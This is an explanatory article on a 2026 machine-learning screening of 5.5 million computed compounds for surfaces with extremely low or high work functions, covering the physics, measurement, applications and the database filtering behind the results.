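# The AI search of 5.5 million compounds for surfaces with extreme work functions

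## What is a work function, and what did the study find?

The work function of a metal surface is the least energy that will take an electron from inside the metal to the vacuum just outside that surface. In most pure metals it comes to roughly 4 to 5 electronvolts (eV), the unit physicists use for the energies of single electrons. Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, describe a computer search for surfaces far outside that range. The four authors are Jun Meng, Ryan Jacobs and John Booske, of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, and Rehan Kapadia, of the University of Southern California. They posted the paper as a preprint in August 2026. They started from about 5.5 million inorganic compounds in two databases and ended with 209 surfaces that have a work function below 2.0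 eV and 227 that have one above 6.0 eV. The low surfaces come from 136 different materials and the high ones from 172. (At one point in the introduction the authors write 219 instead of 209. The abstract, the results and the conclusion all have 209, so 219 is probably a typing error.)

All of these values are calculated, and the team did not make or measure any of the materials. On 7 September, Adrien (2026) covered the work for the French site Techno-Science in *Une IA débusque dans 5,5 millions de matériaux ceux aux propriétés électroniques*, repeating the counts correctly and presenting the result as promising for electronics and future batteries. The battery claim is exaggerated, because the paper mentions battery materials only in a list of fields where computer screening has already sped up discovery. The team mainly has in mind electrical contacts, catalysts and devices that emit electrons.

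The study used three separate trained models, none of them a chatbot, although the French headline credits "une IA" (a single AI). A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees each trained on a different sample of the data, estimates the work function from 15 numbers describing the top layers of atoms. It extends a model from *Discovery of stable surfaces with extreme work functions* (Schindler, Antoniuk and colleagues, 2020). A graph network, which is a neural network that treats a crystal as a set of linked atoms, predicts which compounds are metals. A learned interatomic potential called M3GNet computes the forces between atoms, so that the atoms of a freshly cut surface can shift to more realistic positions.

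The researchers used these models to cut about 11 million candidate surfaces down to about 1,500. They then ran density functional theory (DFT), the standard quantum-mechanical method for computing the properties of solids, on the remaining surfaces. The 209 and 227 are counts of DFT results, so a wrong prediction by the random forest could exclude a good surface but could not put a surface on the final list.

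### Vacuum level minus Fermi level

Physicists write the work function as

Φ = E_vac − E_F.

The electrons in a metal fill the energy states from the lowest up, and the Fermi level E_F is the energy of the highest filled states at absolute zero. The vacuum level E_vac is the energy of an electron at rest just outside the surface. The difference between the two levels is the energy that even the most energetic electrons in a metal at absolute zero need to escape.

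"Just outside" has to mean a specific distance, because a metal still attracts an electron that has just left it. The electron draws positive charge to the surface beneath it, and that charge pulls it back. *Work Function*, a 2023 review by Lin, Jacobs, Booske and colleagues, gives the energy of this pull as −e²/(16πε₀d), where e is the electron's charge, ε₀ the electric constant and d the distance from the surface. Its magnitude is 0.36 eV at 1 nanometre and 0.07 eV at 5 nanometres. Lin and colleagues consider the latter negligible for most purposes, so they take the vacuum level at about 5 nanometres. Much farther out, the electric fields of neighbouring patches of surface would also affect the electron, so the result would no longer describe a single patch.

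The definition is clearest for metals. In a semiconductor or an insulator, the Fermi level usually falls in the band gap, a range of energies where the material has no electron states, so there are no electrons at that energy to remove. Depending on the material, the least energy needed to remove an electron may then lie anywhere between the ionization energy, measured from the top of the filled states, and the electron affinity, measured from the bottom of the empty ones. This is partly why Meng and colleagues studied only metals.

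### One crystal, several surfaces

Strontium titanate, SrTiO₃, is a convenient crystal for seeing how much depends on the surface. Its repeating unit is a cube with strontium atoms at the corners, a titanium atom in the centre and oxygen atoms in the middle of the six faces. (It is an insulator, so it would have failed the study's metals-only filter, but the geometry works the same way in a metal.)

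A facet is the direction in which a crystal is cut. Crystallographers label it with three digits, one for each edge direction of the crystal's repeating unit. The (001) cut crosses one edge direction and runs parallel to the other two, so in a cubic crystal it is parallel to a face of the cube. The (110) cut crosses two edge directions and runs parallel to the third, so it cuts diagonally through the cube.

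The same facet can expose different atoms. Seen from the side, (001) strontium titanate is a stack of flat layers that alternate between strontium with oxygen (SrO) and titanium with oxygen (TiO₂). A cut can expose either layer, so this facet has two possible terminations, as the exposed layers are called. Compounds with four or five elements and less symmetry can have many more, which is how the study's 355,000 metallic compounds yielded about 11 million surfaces.

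Although the crystal's interior is the same for both terminations, their work functions differ because of the surface dipole, a thin sheet of negative charge facing a thin sheet of positive charge in the crystal's outermost layers. An electron leaving the crystal has to cross both sheets. The work function goes up if the negative sheet is on the outside, because it repels the electron, and goes down if the positive sheet is on the outside. The layers come in opposite orders on the SrO and TiO₂ terminations, so their dipoles point in opposite directions.

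The size of the shift follows from elementary electrostatics. If each patch of surface with area A carries a dipole moment p, the work function changes by ep/(ε₀A). A dipole moment of one debye, about half that of a water molecule, on every 0.1 square nanometre changes the work function by 3.8 eV. That is nearly the whole work function of an ordinary metal, even though the charge is rearranged only one or two atoms deep.

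Even a pure metal, which contains only one kind of atom, has a surface dipole. The physicist Roman Smoluchowski explained why in 1941. Electrons spill slightly past the last layer of nuclei, which puts negative charge on the outside and raises the work function. They also flow sideways into the hollows between the surface atoms, which smooths the electron cloud and lowers the work function. Lin and colleagues put each effect at a few tenths of an eV and note that they do not fully cancel. Smoothing is stronger on rough, loosely packed facets, so these tend to have lower work functions. Tran, Li and colleagues, in *Anisotropic work function of elemental crystals* (2019), calculated facet-by-facet values for about 72 elements. They report that in metals with copper's crystal structure, the work function is usually highest on the (111) facet, then (100), then (110), which is also the order from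 most to least densely packed. Aluminium has this structure but breaks the pattern in their results.

How much the facet matters therefore depends on the kind of solid. Meng and colleagues give the usual spread between facets of a metal as 0.1 to 0.3 eV, and typically less than 0.5 eV. In solids made of ions, such as perovskite oxides like strontium titanate, facets can differ by whole electronvolts, and the dipole alone can shift the work function by a few eV. Many of the compounds in the search are metallic but contain sulfur, selenium, phosphorus or arsenic next to strongly electron-donating metals, so the small spread seen in elemental metals may not apply to them.

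The headline numbers are counts of surfaces for the same reason. A compound on the low list has at least one surface, made by a particular cut with a particular layer on top, whose work function comes out below 2.0 eV. Its other surfaces may have ordinary work functions. Adding foreign atoms to a surface also changes its work function. Tungsten averages about 4.5 eV, and less than a single layer of barium and oxygen atoms lowers that to an effective value of about 2 eV. Manufacturers of high-power vacuum tubes already rely on this effect.

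### Reading a work function off a calculation

Simulations usually represent a crystal surface with a slab, a thin sheet of the crystal with vacuum on both sides, because a computer cannot hold a crystal that goes on forever beneath its surface. The program repeats the slab and its vacuum endlessly in all three directions, and the vacuum has to be thick enough that one copy does not disturb the next. Meng and colleagues used 20 ångströms (2 nanometres) on each side of the slab, 40 in total. Lin and colleagues consider a vacuum region of 15 to 20 ångströms typically sufficient.

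DFT then calculates how the electrons are distributed among the atoms. Computers can't directly solve the equations of quantum mechanics for hundreds of electrons that all repel one another. Pierre Hohenberg and Walter Kohn showed in the 1960s that the lowest energy of such a system depends only on the electron density, the amount of electronic charge at each point. This allows a much easier calculation, in which each electron moves separately in a field produced by the nuclei and the total density. The program starts from a guess at the density, solves for the electrons, computes a new density from the result and repeats until the density stops changing. One term in the energy, which accounts for the subtler quantum effects between electrons, has no known exact formula, so researchers approximate it. This study uses PBE, one of the most common approximations.

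The work function is the vacuum level minus the Fermi level, and both come from the finished calculation. The Fermi level is part of the standard output. To find the vacuum level, one averages the electrostatic potential over planes parallel to the surface and plots the average against height. The curve oscillates through the layers of atoms, rises steeply at the surface and levels off in the vacuum. The potential at that plateau is the vacuum level. When the top and bottom of a slab have different terminations, the slab has an overall dipole, and its repeated copies produce an artificial electric field that tilts the plateau. Meng and colleagues applied a standard correction to remove this field.

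Lin and colleagues conclude that careful DFT calculations typically come within 0.2 to 0.3 eV of measured work functions. The errors are systematic, though. Tran and colleagues found that PBE values for individual facets of the elements were on average 0.30 eV lower than measurements on single crystals, and the gap was larger at lower work functions. If the same bias holds for the compounds in the new search, some surfaces calculated at 1.8 or 1.9 eV would measure above 2.0 eV. The bias would do no harm at the high end, where the real values would be even higher than the calculated ones. Whether the bias extends to compounds is an open question, because Tran and colleagues tested only elements.

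Sometimes a calculation disagrees with an experiment because the calculated surface differs from the real one. Lin and colleagues discuss Scott Chambers and Peter Sushko's comparison of theory and measurement for strontium titanate. The results differed by less than 0.3 eV on the TiO₂ termination but by about 1 eV on the SrO termination, probably because the real SrO surface was missing some strontium atoms.

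### Measuring it

The most common laboratory method for measuring a work function is ultraviolet photoelectron spectroscopy (UPS). The experimenter shines ultraviolet light of a known photon energy hν on the sample and records the energies of the electrons that come out. The fastest electrons started at the Fermi level, and the slowest had barely enough energy to escape. If W is the width of the spectrum between these two limits, the work function is hν − W. With a helium lamp, which gives photons of 21.2 eV, a spectrum 16.7 eV wide means a work function of 4.5 eV.

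The Kelvin probe measures work function without ejecting electrons. When a wire connects two different metals, their Fermi levels line up, and a voltage set by the difference in their work functions appears between their surfaces. The instrument holds a metal tip of known work function near the sample and applies a steady voltage plus a small alternating one. The alternating voltage makes the force on the tip oscillate, and the part of the force at the same frequency disappears exactly when the steady voltage cancels the voltage between the surfaces. That steady voltage gives the difference in work function between the sample and the tip.

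Both methods can give a correct reading that is still hard to match to a calculated surface. Most real samples are patchworks of small crystals with different facets exposed. Electric fields from neighbouring patches hold back electrons leaving a patch with a low work function, and UPS usually measures an average weighted by area. Lin and colleagues estimate that when patches differ by about 1 eV, a typical instrument can pick out the lowest value only if the patches are larger than about a tenth of a millimetre. They describe a test surface with alternating stripes of two organic coatings, at 4.3 eV and 5.4 eV. UPS gave the average, but a Kelvin probe on a scanning force microscope, with its tip about 10 nanometres from the surface, could tell the stripes apart. Checking one of the 436 surfaces from the search will require either a large, clean crystal face with the right layer on top or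 a microscope of this kind.

It is also hard to keep the surface in its original state. Many Kelvin probes operate in air, where oxygen and water settle on the sample and change its work function. UPS runs in a vacuum, but its light can damage the sample. Lin and colleagues cite a case in which the work function of indium tin oxide, a transparent conductor, fell permanently from 4.55 to 3.90 eV after the measurement.

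Researchers who work on electron emitters often infer the work function from the current a hot surface emits. Lin and colleagues simulated this current for a checkerboard of 10-micrometre squares, half with a work function of 2 eV and half with 4 eV. When they fitted the usual emission formula to the current, they got a work function of 1.57 eV, lower than that of any square.

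## Why do engineers want very low or very high work functions?

A surface with a low work function gives off electrons easily, so it can emit a large current without being extremely hot. A surface with a high work function takes electrons in, so it is useful as the contact that collects positive charge in a solar cell.

### Current from a hot surface

In a hot metal, a small share of the electrons have enough energy to escape. The Richardson–Laue–Dushman equation gives the current they carry per unit of surface area:

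J = A T² exp(−Φ/kT).

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, Φ is the work function and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.62 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. The prefactor A combines physical constants and is about 120 A/cm²K², although values fitted to real materials often differ. The exponential term comes from the share of electrons with enough energy to get over the barrier.

At 1,200 K, kT is 0.103 eV and AT² is about 1.7 × 10⁸ A/cm². Tungsten, with a work function of 4.5 eV, would emit only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ A/cm². A surface at 2.0 eV would emit about 0.7 A/cm², and one at 1.5 eV about 87 A/cm².

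Meng and colleagues write in their introduction that lowering the work function by only 0.1 to 0.2 eV can raise the emission current by orders of magnitude at a fixed temperature. Readers can check this with the equation, in which lowering the work function by ΔΦ multiplies the current by exp(ΔΦ/kT), whatever the starting value.

| Reduction in work function | Gain at 1,200 K | Gain at 600 K | Gain at 300 K |
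|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 eV | 2.6 times | 7 times | 48 times |
| 0.2 eV | 7 times | 48 times | 2,300 times |
| 0.3 eV | 18 times | 330 times | 110,000 times |
| 0.5 eV | 130 times | 16,000 times | 250 million times |

The statement holds at room temperature, but the currents there are too small to matter. At 300 K, a square centimetre with a work function of 2.0 eV emits about one electron every two years. Lowering the work function to 1.8 eV raises this to one electron every seven hours. At 1,200 K, where such a surface emits a useful current, the same 0.2 eV reduction increases the current by a factor of 7. *The Quest for Low Work Function Materials*, a review by Bellucci (2026), states more carefully that a reduction of 0.3 to 0.5 eV is needed to gain "some orders of magnitude". At 1,200 K, a reduction of that size increases the current by one to two orders of magnitude.

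A lower work function can also let a device emit the same current at a lower temperature. A surface at 2.0 eV needs 1,200 K to emit 0.7 A/cm², but one at 1.8 eV needs only about 1,090 K and one at 1.5 eV about 925 K. Bellucci's reason for aiming below about 2 eV is that a cooler device undergoes less thermal stress, lasts longer and can use a wider range of materials.

### Pulling electrons out with a field

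An electric field that pulls electrons away from the surface lowers the barrier. Lin and colleagues give the reduction, called the Schottky effect, as √(e³F/4πε₀), where F is the field strength. At 100 million volts per metre it comes to 0.38 eV.

At fields of a few billion volts per metre, electrons no longer need heat. The field tilts the energy of the vacuum so steeply that the barrier becomes a thin triangle, and electrons can tunnel through it, as quantum mechanics allows. For a work function of 4.5 eV and a field of 3 volts per nanometre, the triangle is 1.5 nanometres wide at the Fermi level. This is field emission, and in its simplest form the Fowler–Nordheim equation gives the current as

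J ∝ (F²/Φ) exp(−bΦ^(3/2)/F),

where b is about 6.8 if F is in volts per nanometre and Φ in eV. The work function appears to the power 3/2 because lowering it makes the triangle both lower and thinner. Going from 4.5 to 2.0 eV keeps the exponential term the same at a field 3.4 times weaker. Engineers usually get the necessary field by shaping the emitter into a sharp tip, where the field concentrates.

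### Turning heat into electricity

A thermionic energy converter is a heat engine whose working fluid is electrons. It has two plates with a gap between them. The hot plate (the emitter) gives off electrons, and the cooler plate (the collector) catches them. The electrons then return to the emitter through an external circuit, where they do useful work.

Leaving the emitter costs an electron the emitter's work function, Φ_E. When it enters the collector, it drops by the collector's work function, Φ_C, and that energy turns into heat. What remains for the circuit is roughly

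V = (Φ_E − Φ_C)/e.

The collector therefore needs the very low work function. The emitter's only has to be low enough to supply the current at the available temperature, and lowering it further reduces the output voltage. For example, an emitter with a work function of 2.5 eV at 1,600 K gives about 4.1 A/cm². If the collector's work function is 1.5 eV, the output is 1.0 volt and about 4 W/cm². Lowering it to 1.0 eV raises the output to 1.5 volts and about 6 W/cm² at the same current.

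These figures leave out several losses, one of which gets worse as the collector's work function falls. The collector is warm too, so it emits electrons back towards the emitter. At 800 K, a collector with a work function of 1.5 eV sends back only about 0.03 A/cm², but one with a work function of 1.0 eV would send back 38 A/cm², far more than it receives. Cooling it to about 600 K would reduce this to 0.2 A/cm². An extremely low work function therefore helps only if the collector can be kept cool.

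The other big loss is space charge. Electrons crossing the gap repel those behind them and push many of them back to the emitter. Engineers in the 1960s dealt with this by filling the gap with caesium vapour, whose positive ions cancel the electrons' charge. The caesium also coats the electrodes and lowers their work functions. *The 2026 thermionic converters roadmap* (Bellucci, Trucchi and colleagues, 2026), a survey by many research groups, reports that such devices reached about 10 W/cm² and 15% efficiency and lasted up to five years. Soviet TOPAZ satellites drew several kilowatts from thermionic converters for up to a year.

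Maintaining the caesium plasma uses about half a volt. Engineers add this to the collector's work function to get the "back voltage", the total that the device loses, which was 2.0 to 2.2 volts in the historical designs. The alternative is to put the plates only a few micrometres apart, so that few electrons are in the gap at any time. But it is difficult to hold two plates that close together at very different temperatures without too much heat leaking across. Caesium devices with gaps under 4 micrometres have now passed 1 W/cm², according to Bellucci and colleagues.

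The efficiency of thermionic converters has improved little in half a century. According to the roadmap's chapter on space charge, measured efficiencies are typically around 10%, and below 20%, compared with an ambitious theoretical target of about 50%. In *Progress Toward High Power Output in Thermionic Energy Converters*, Campbell, Celenza and colleagues (2021) considered more than 30% possible but knew of no prototype close to it. They noted that many recent experiments had produced only milliwatts per square centimetre or less, partly because researchers ran them below 1,300 K.

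A collector with a lower work function would help. Some researchers have reported work functions as low as 0.95 eV in caesium devices, and the roadmap estimates that such a surface could bring the efficiency close to 40% if others can reproduce it and it works with a better remedy for space charge. In one converter model, changing the collector's work function by 0.1 eV alters the predicted performance by more than 20%, but changing the gap by 2 micrometres can more than double it, so a new material would solve only part of the problem. Caesium and oxygen together already give about 1 eV in a very good vacuum, so a solid at 1.5 or 1.9 eV would need to be more stable to compete.

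A collector also has to absorb the electrons that reach it. The roadmap cites measurements on two chromium films coated with caesium. A film made of tiny crystals absorbed about 96% of slow electrons, while one with a single, well-ordered (110) surface absorbed 79%. The perfect crystal facets that a computer search considers may therefore be worse collectors than their work functions suggest.

Most uses of thermionic converters are still at the laboratory stage because of problems with vacuum sealing, long-term stability and cost, according to the roadmap. Thermionic emission itself is an established technology, used in electron microscopes and vacuum gauges.

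### Contacts that collect holes

When light hits the semiconductor in a solar cell, it lifts electrons from the filled states (the valence band) across the band gap into the empty ones (the conduction band). Each electron leaves behind a hole, a vacancy that moves through the material like a positive charge. The cell produces power only if the electrons leave through one contact and the holes through the other. An organic LED works in reverse. One contact supplies electrons and the other holes, and the device emits light where the electrons and holes meet.

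Whether a contact suits holes or electrons depends, in the simplest theory, on how its work function compares with the semiconductor's ionization energy I (from the top of the valence band to the vacuum level) and electron affinity χ (from the bottom of the conduction band). If the vacuum levels of the two materials line up where they touch, the barriers are

- for holes: I − Φ
- for electrons: Φ − χ

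The lead-iodide perovskites in many experimental solar cells have an ionization energy of roughly 5.5 eV and an electron affinity of roughly 3.9 eV. A metal with a work function of 4.5 eV makes a poor hole contact for them, because the barrier is 1.0 eV for holes and only 0.6 eV for electrons. With a work function of 5.4 eV, the barrier is 0.1 eV for holes and 1.5 eV for electrons, so holes pass and electrons stay in the cell. At 5.5 eV the hole barrier disappears, and in this model a work function above 6.0 eV makes the holes no easier to collect. Such a high work function is more useful with materials whose filled states lie deeper, including some of the organic molecules in LEDs. Meng and colleagues mention organic LEDs, organic solar cells and perovskite solar cells as uses for their high-work-function surfaces.

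The barrier for electrons matters because any electron that gets over it recombines with a hole or leaves through the wrong contact. This leakage also follows the Richardson equation, with the barrier in place of the work function and a somewhat different prefactor. At room temperature, with the standard prefactor, a barrier of 0.6 eV lets through up to about 0.9 milliamperes per square centimetre, and one of 0.8 eV about 0.4 microamperes. If the barrier follows the work function, changing the work function by 0.2 eV changes the leakage by orders of magnitude.

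The energy barrier between a metal and a semiconductor often depends less on the metal's work function than simple theory predicts. The interface usually has electron states with energies inside the semiconductor's band gap. Charge flows into or out of these states and forms a dipole that cancels much of the difference between one metal and another. Physicists call this Fermi-level pinning, because the Fermi level ends up at nearly the same place in the gap whichever metal they use. They measure it with S, the change in the barrier divided by the change in the work function, which is 1 in the simple theory and 0 when the pinning is complete. S is about 0.3 for silicon and about 0.1 for gallium arsenide, so on gallium arsenide a metal with a work function 1 eV higher changes the barrier by only about 0.1 eV.

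The extreme work functions of surfaces from the new search depend partly on the dipole in the outermost atoms, which border a vacuum. In a contact, those atoms bond to another solid, which can change or remove the dipole. The calculated work function is therefore a much better guide to emission into a vacuum than to the behaviour of a contact.

Low work functions are useful in contacts too. The contact that handles electrons should have a small barrier, Φ − χ, and Bellucci argues that electrodes with work functions below about 2 eV could allow this without heavy doping (adding many foreign atoms to the semiconductor). A hybrid device that puts a solar cell behind a transparent thermionic collector needs both kinds of contact in the same place. It uses the light from the hot emitter as well as its electrons. In the two-terminal version, the electrons enter the cell's valence band, so the front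 of the cell has to be a hole contact. Hole contacts tend to have high work functions, which reduces the thermionic voltage. Bellucci and colleagues suggest placing a tunnel junction, a pair of very heavily doped layers, under the surface so that the top layer can have a low work function.

Solar-cell researchers can also adjust a contact without a new metal. A single layer of molecules that have their own dipole can shift an electrode's work function. 吴 and 王 (2026), in *AI助力筛选高性能钙钛矿界面材料*, describe a computer search for such molecules by a team at the University of Science and Technology of China and other institutions. The team assembled 300 candidates from fragments of carbazole compounds, kept the 124 with suitable energy levels and ranked them on eight properties, including how easy they would be to make. They then synthesized three of the top candidates. A perovskite cell made with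 the best one had an efficiency of 27.2% and kept about 95% of its initial performance after 2,000 hours of continuous light at 65 °C.

### Catalysts

Many chemical reactions begin when a catalyst passes an electron to a molecule on its surface. The extra electron can weaken a bond in the molecule. This transfer takes less energy when the catalyst has a low work function, so Meng and colleagues suggest such materials as catalysts for reduction reactions, in which molecules gain electrons. Their examples are perovskite oxides and MXenes, which are thin sheets of metal carbides or nitrides. The work function is only a rough guide, though. A good catalyst also has to bind the molecules tightly enough for them to react but loosely enough to release the products, and the molecules themselves change the work function when they attach. In electrocatalysis, where the surface is an electrode in a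 liquid, the applied voltage sets the energy of the electrons, so the work function of the clean surface matters mostly because it affects how charge and molecules are arranged at the interface.

### Batteries

The French news report's link to batteries is weaker still. Lin and colleagues' review lists the main application areas as vacuum electronics, solid-state electronics, catalysis and energy harvesting, and batteries aren't among them. Some of the confusion may come from the word "energy". One chapter of the thermionic roadmap describes solar cells and thermionic converters as energy storage devices, although they convert energy rather than store it.

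The work function doesn't set a battery's voltage. When a lithium-ion battery discharges, a lithium ion moves through the electrolyte from one electrode to the other while an electron takes the external circuit. The voltage at equilibrium is

V = (μ_neg − μ_pos)/e,

where μ is the chemical potential of lithium, meaning the energy of adding one more lithium atom, ion and electron together, to the interior of the negative or positive electrode. Two facets of the same electrode crystal can have quite different work functions, but they give the same voltage, because the lithium inside is the same.

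Work functions come up in research on the interfaces inside batteries. An electrode whose electrons have high energy can pass them to the electrolyte and decompose it, and the products form a film on the electrode. Researchers also use differences in work function to estimate which way charge will flow between an electrode and a coating or solid electrolyte, and how strong the resulting electric field will be. These estimates are approximate because ions move as well as electrons, and the film soon replaces the original surface. The stability of the electrolyte depends on the energies of whole chemical reactions, which the work function doesn't measure.

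An extremely low work function could well be a drawback in a battery. Lithium metal, with a work function of about 2.9 eV, already reacts with the usual liquid electrolytes. Many surfaces with work functions below 2.0 eV contain elements that give up electrons just as readily, so they would probably react too. A high-work-function coating might reduce electron leakage into the electrolyte, but it would also have to let lithium ions through. The search did not calculate how ions move in any of its materials.

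## Where did the 5.5 million compounds come from, and which were kept?

The compounds came from two public databases of computed crystals. GNoME, built by Google DeepMind, supplied 384,872, and Alexandria, run mainly from Ruhr University Bochum in Germany, supplied 5,068,744. Nobody has made most of these crystals. A typical entry gives the positions of the atoms in the repeating unit, and an energy and other properties calculated with DFT. Meng and colleagues removed compounds that were radioactive, unstable or not metallic, which left 354,822, or 6.5% of the total.

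### How the two databases grew

GNoME is short for Graph Networks for Materials Exploration. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, started from crystals in older databases and swapped some elements for others, sometimes replacing only some of an element's atoms. This gave more than a billion candidates. In each of six rounds, graph networks estimated the energies, and the team ran DFT on the most promising crystals, added the results to the training data and retrained the networks. The share of the networks' picks that were stable in DFT rose from less than 6% at the start to more than 80% by the end.

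In a second approach, the team gave the networks only chemical formulas and tried 100 random arrangements of atoms for each promising formula. This approach's success rate rose from under 3% to 33%.

The project found 2.2 million structures that were stable compared with everything in the older databases. About 381,000 were still stable once the team had also compared them with one another. DeepMind released this list, and Meng and colleagues took their GNoME compounds from it. Merchant and colleagues found that other researchers had independently made 736 of the crystals, about 0.2%.

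Alexandria is older, and its compounds come from a wider mix of methods. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (Cavignac, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes how those methods changed. In 2017, Alexandria's builders took simple known arrangements of atoms and tried every combination of elements in them, with a success rate of around 0.1%. Swapping only chemically similar elements raised the rate to as much as 9%. In the current procedure, a generative model proposes crystals, a learned interatomic potential moves the atoms to better positions, a graph network estimates the crystals' stability, and DFT checks the best candidates. The latest expansion began with 119 million candidates and added 1.3 million compounds, of which 74,000 are stable.

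Alexandria includes compounds that turned out to be unstable, unlike the GNoME release. It now has about 5.8 million structures, of which only 175,000 are stable according to the database's own calculations. Known compounds must be a small minority, because the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of crystals that people have made, has about 200,000 entries according to Merchant and colleagues. Even if Alexandria contained all of them, they would be about 4% of the compounds Meng and colleagues took from it.

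The study's reference list cites the wrong Alexandria, a library of molecular properties described in a 2018 paper. The study clearly used the crystal database, since its text describes "DFT-relaxed 3D inorganic structures". *Improving machine-learning models in materials science through large datasets* (Schmidt, Cerqueira and colleagues, 2024) presented that database when it had just passed 5 million entries. On Alexandria's *About* page, its maintainers now ask users to cite the paper by Cavignac and colleagues.

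A future search could start from a much larger pool. *Materials research with a general-purpose agent* (2026) describes more than 400 million additional structures in Alexandria, whose atomic positions were computed only by learned potentials.

### No radioactive elements

The first filter removed every compound containing any of 37 radioactive elements, from technetium to oganesson. Most of these elements are too scarce or too dangerous to use in an electrode. The random forest's training data also contained no actinides (the heavy elements from actinium to lawrencium), so its predictions for them would have been guesses.

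This filter affected many of GNoME's compounds. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, Cheetham and Seshadri (2024) counted 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium, protactinium and similar elements in GNoME's list, and another 23,529 that contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together these make up 11% of the list.

### Stable compounds and the convex hull

The second filter checks whether a compound is stable against breaking down into other compounds. A compound can release energy when it forms from its elements and still be unstable if a mixture of other compounds has even less energy.

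Hydrogen and oxygen are a simple example. If the energy of the pure elements is set to zero, measured heats of formation put water at about −0.99 eV per atom and hydrogen peroxide at about −0.49 eV per atom. On a plot of energy against the share of oxygen atoms, a straight line from water, at one third, to pure oxygen gives the energy of mixtures of the two. At a share of one half, the same as in hydrogen peroxide, the line is at −0.74 eV per atom. Hydrogen peroxide is therefore 0.25 eV, or 250 meV, per atom above the lowest-energy mixture with the same composition, and it gives off that energy when it breaks down into water and oxygen.

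The lowest set of such lines, drawn through all the known compounds of the elements involved, is the convex hull. For hydrogen and oxygen it runs from hydrogen to water to oxygen, and *A Perspective on Conventional High-Temperature Superconductors at High Pressure* (2019) uses the same pair to show that water is the only compound on it. With three elements the lines become triangles, but the principle is the same. The energy above the hull is the vertical distance from a compound to the hull:

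E_hull = E(compound) − E(best mixture of competing compounds).

Meng and colleagues kept compounds with an energy above the hull of at most 50 meV per atom. Some tolerance makes sense because DFT energies have errors and chemists can make many compounds that are slightly unstable. Even a compound far above this limit, such as hydrogen peroxide, can survive for years in a bottle.

This removed most of Alexandria's entries. *Developments and applications of the OPTIMADE API for materials discovery* (Evans, Bergsma and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early 2024 about 17% of Alexandria's three-dimensional entries (771,696 of 4,489,295) were within 50 meV per atom of the hull. GNoME's compounds were all on the hull already, according to GNoME's own data.

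That qualification matters because a hull depends on which compounds are used to build it. A newly found compound can lower the hull and leave an older one above it. GNoME's discoveries left at least 5,000 compounds above the hull that the earlier databases had listed as stable, and Merchant and colleagues expected later discoveries to do the same to some of GNoME's compounds. Meng and colleagues used the stability values that came with each database and did not describe building a combined hull, so some of the GNoME compounds may be less stable than listed.

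### Metals only

The random forest was trained only on metals, so the third filter removed everything else in two steps. The first step dropped compounds with a band gap above zero in the databases. Those gaps were calculated with PBE, which is known to underestimate band gaps and can reduce a small one to zero, making a semiconductor look like a metal.

To catch such cases, the authors used a graph network that Jacobs and others published in 2021. It was trained on measured band gaps and on gaps calculated with PBE and with HSE, an approximation that is more accurate than PBE but takes much more computation. The authors used the network to estimate each compound's HSE gap and dropped every compound whose estimate was above zero.

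Meng and colleagues give other reasons for leaving out semiconductors and insulators, besides the ambiguity in their work functions. Locating the edges of a band gap accurately takes more computation than the team could do at this scale. The surface atoms of non-metals are also more likely to rearrange, so a simple cut through the crystal may look nothing like the real surface. As a result, the search could not find any semiconducting emitters, and the team names non-metals as a subject for later work.

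### From compounds to surfaces

The authors call the combined effect of these filters a 44% reduction, but their counts give 93.5%. They do not explain the 44% figure.

The authors next cut each remaining crystal along six simple directions: (100), (010), (001), (110), (101) and (111). They used software released by Schindler and colleagues, which drops any direction equivalent to another by symmetry. In a cubic crystal, the first three directions give equivalent facets, as do (110) and (101), so three distinct facets remain. In a crystal whose three edges all have different lengths, all six can be distinct. The (011) facet can also be distinct in such a crystal, but it isn't on the list, so the search probably skipped some simple surfaces of less symmetric crystals.

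Most of the growth in numbers came from the different terminations of each facet.

| | Compounds at the start | Kept | Share kept | Surfaces | Surfaces per compound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME | 384,872 | 143,469 | 37% | 6.5 million | 45 |
| Alexandria | 5,068,744 | 211,353 | 4.2% | 4.2 million | 20 |
| Both | 5,453,616 | 354,822 | 6.5% | 10.7 million | 30 |

GNoME contributed 7% of the initial compounds but 61% of the surfaces. Its compounds passed the filters more often than the others and gave more than twice as many surfaces each, on average. They tend to contain four or five elements and to have little symmetry, which gives them more terminations. Some of this variety may be an artefact, for reasons raised soon after GNoME's release.

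### The dispute over predicted crystals

Merchant and colleagues presented GNoME as "an order-of-magnitude expansion in stable materials known to humanity". Cheetham and Seshadri, two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, disagreed, reporting "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once new, believable and useful.

Their main objection is about disorder. In many real crystals, two similar elements share the same kind of site at random. A DFT calculation has to put a particular atom on each site, so it always describes an ordered crystal. GNoME's predicted TbSmSeO₂, for example, has terbium and samarium on separate sites. The two elements have the same charge and almost the same size, and Cheetham and Seshadri consider it practically certain that they would mix. The mixed crystal would have the same structure as La₂SeO₂, which chemists have known since 1960.

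Randomly mixing equal amounts of two elements over a set of sites lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, which is 76 meV at 1,000 °C. An ordered arrangement is stable at that temperature only if its energy is lower than the random mixture's by more than this, and swapping two neighbouring lanthanides usually changes the energy very little. The databases compare energies at absolute zero, where the mixing term vanishes, so the ordered version appears more stable however small its energy advantage.

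Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten GNoME entries at random and found a known structure corresponding to each. In most cases the known structure had higher symmetry, because placing similar atoms in separate positions breaks the symmetry. The same pattern appears across GNoME, where the four most common symmetry types all lack a centre of symmetry and cover about a third of the crystals. In the ICSD, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a centre, and it covers 1%.

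Their objection on usefulness was partly about the word "material", which they use only for a compound that someone has shown does something. The GNoME team had shown this for very few of its compounds. The work function search is an attempt to fill that gap, although its evidence is also computed.

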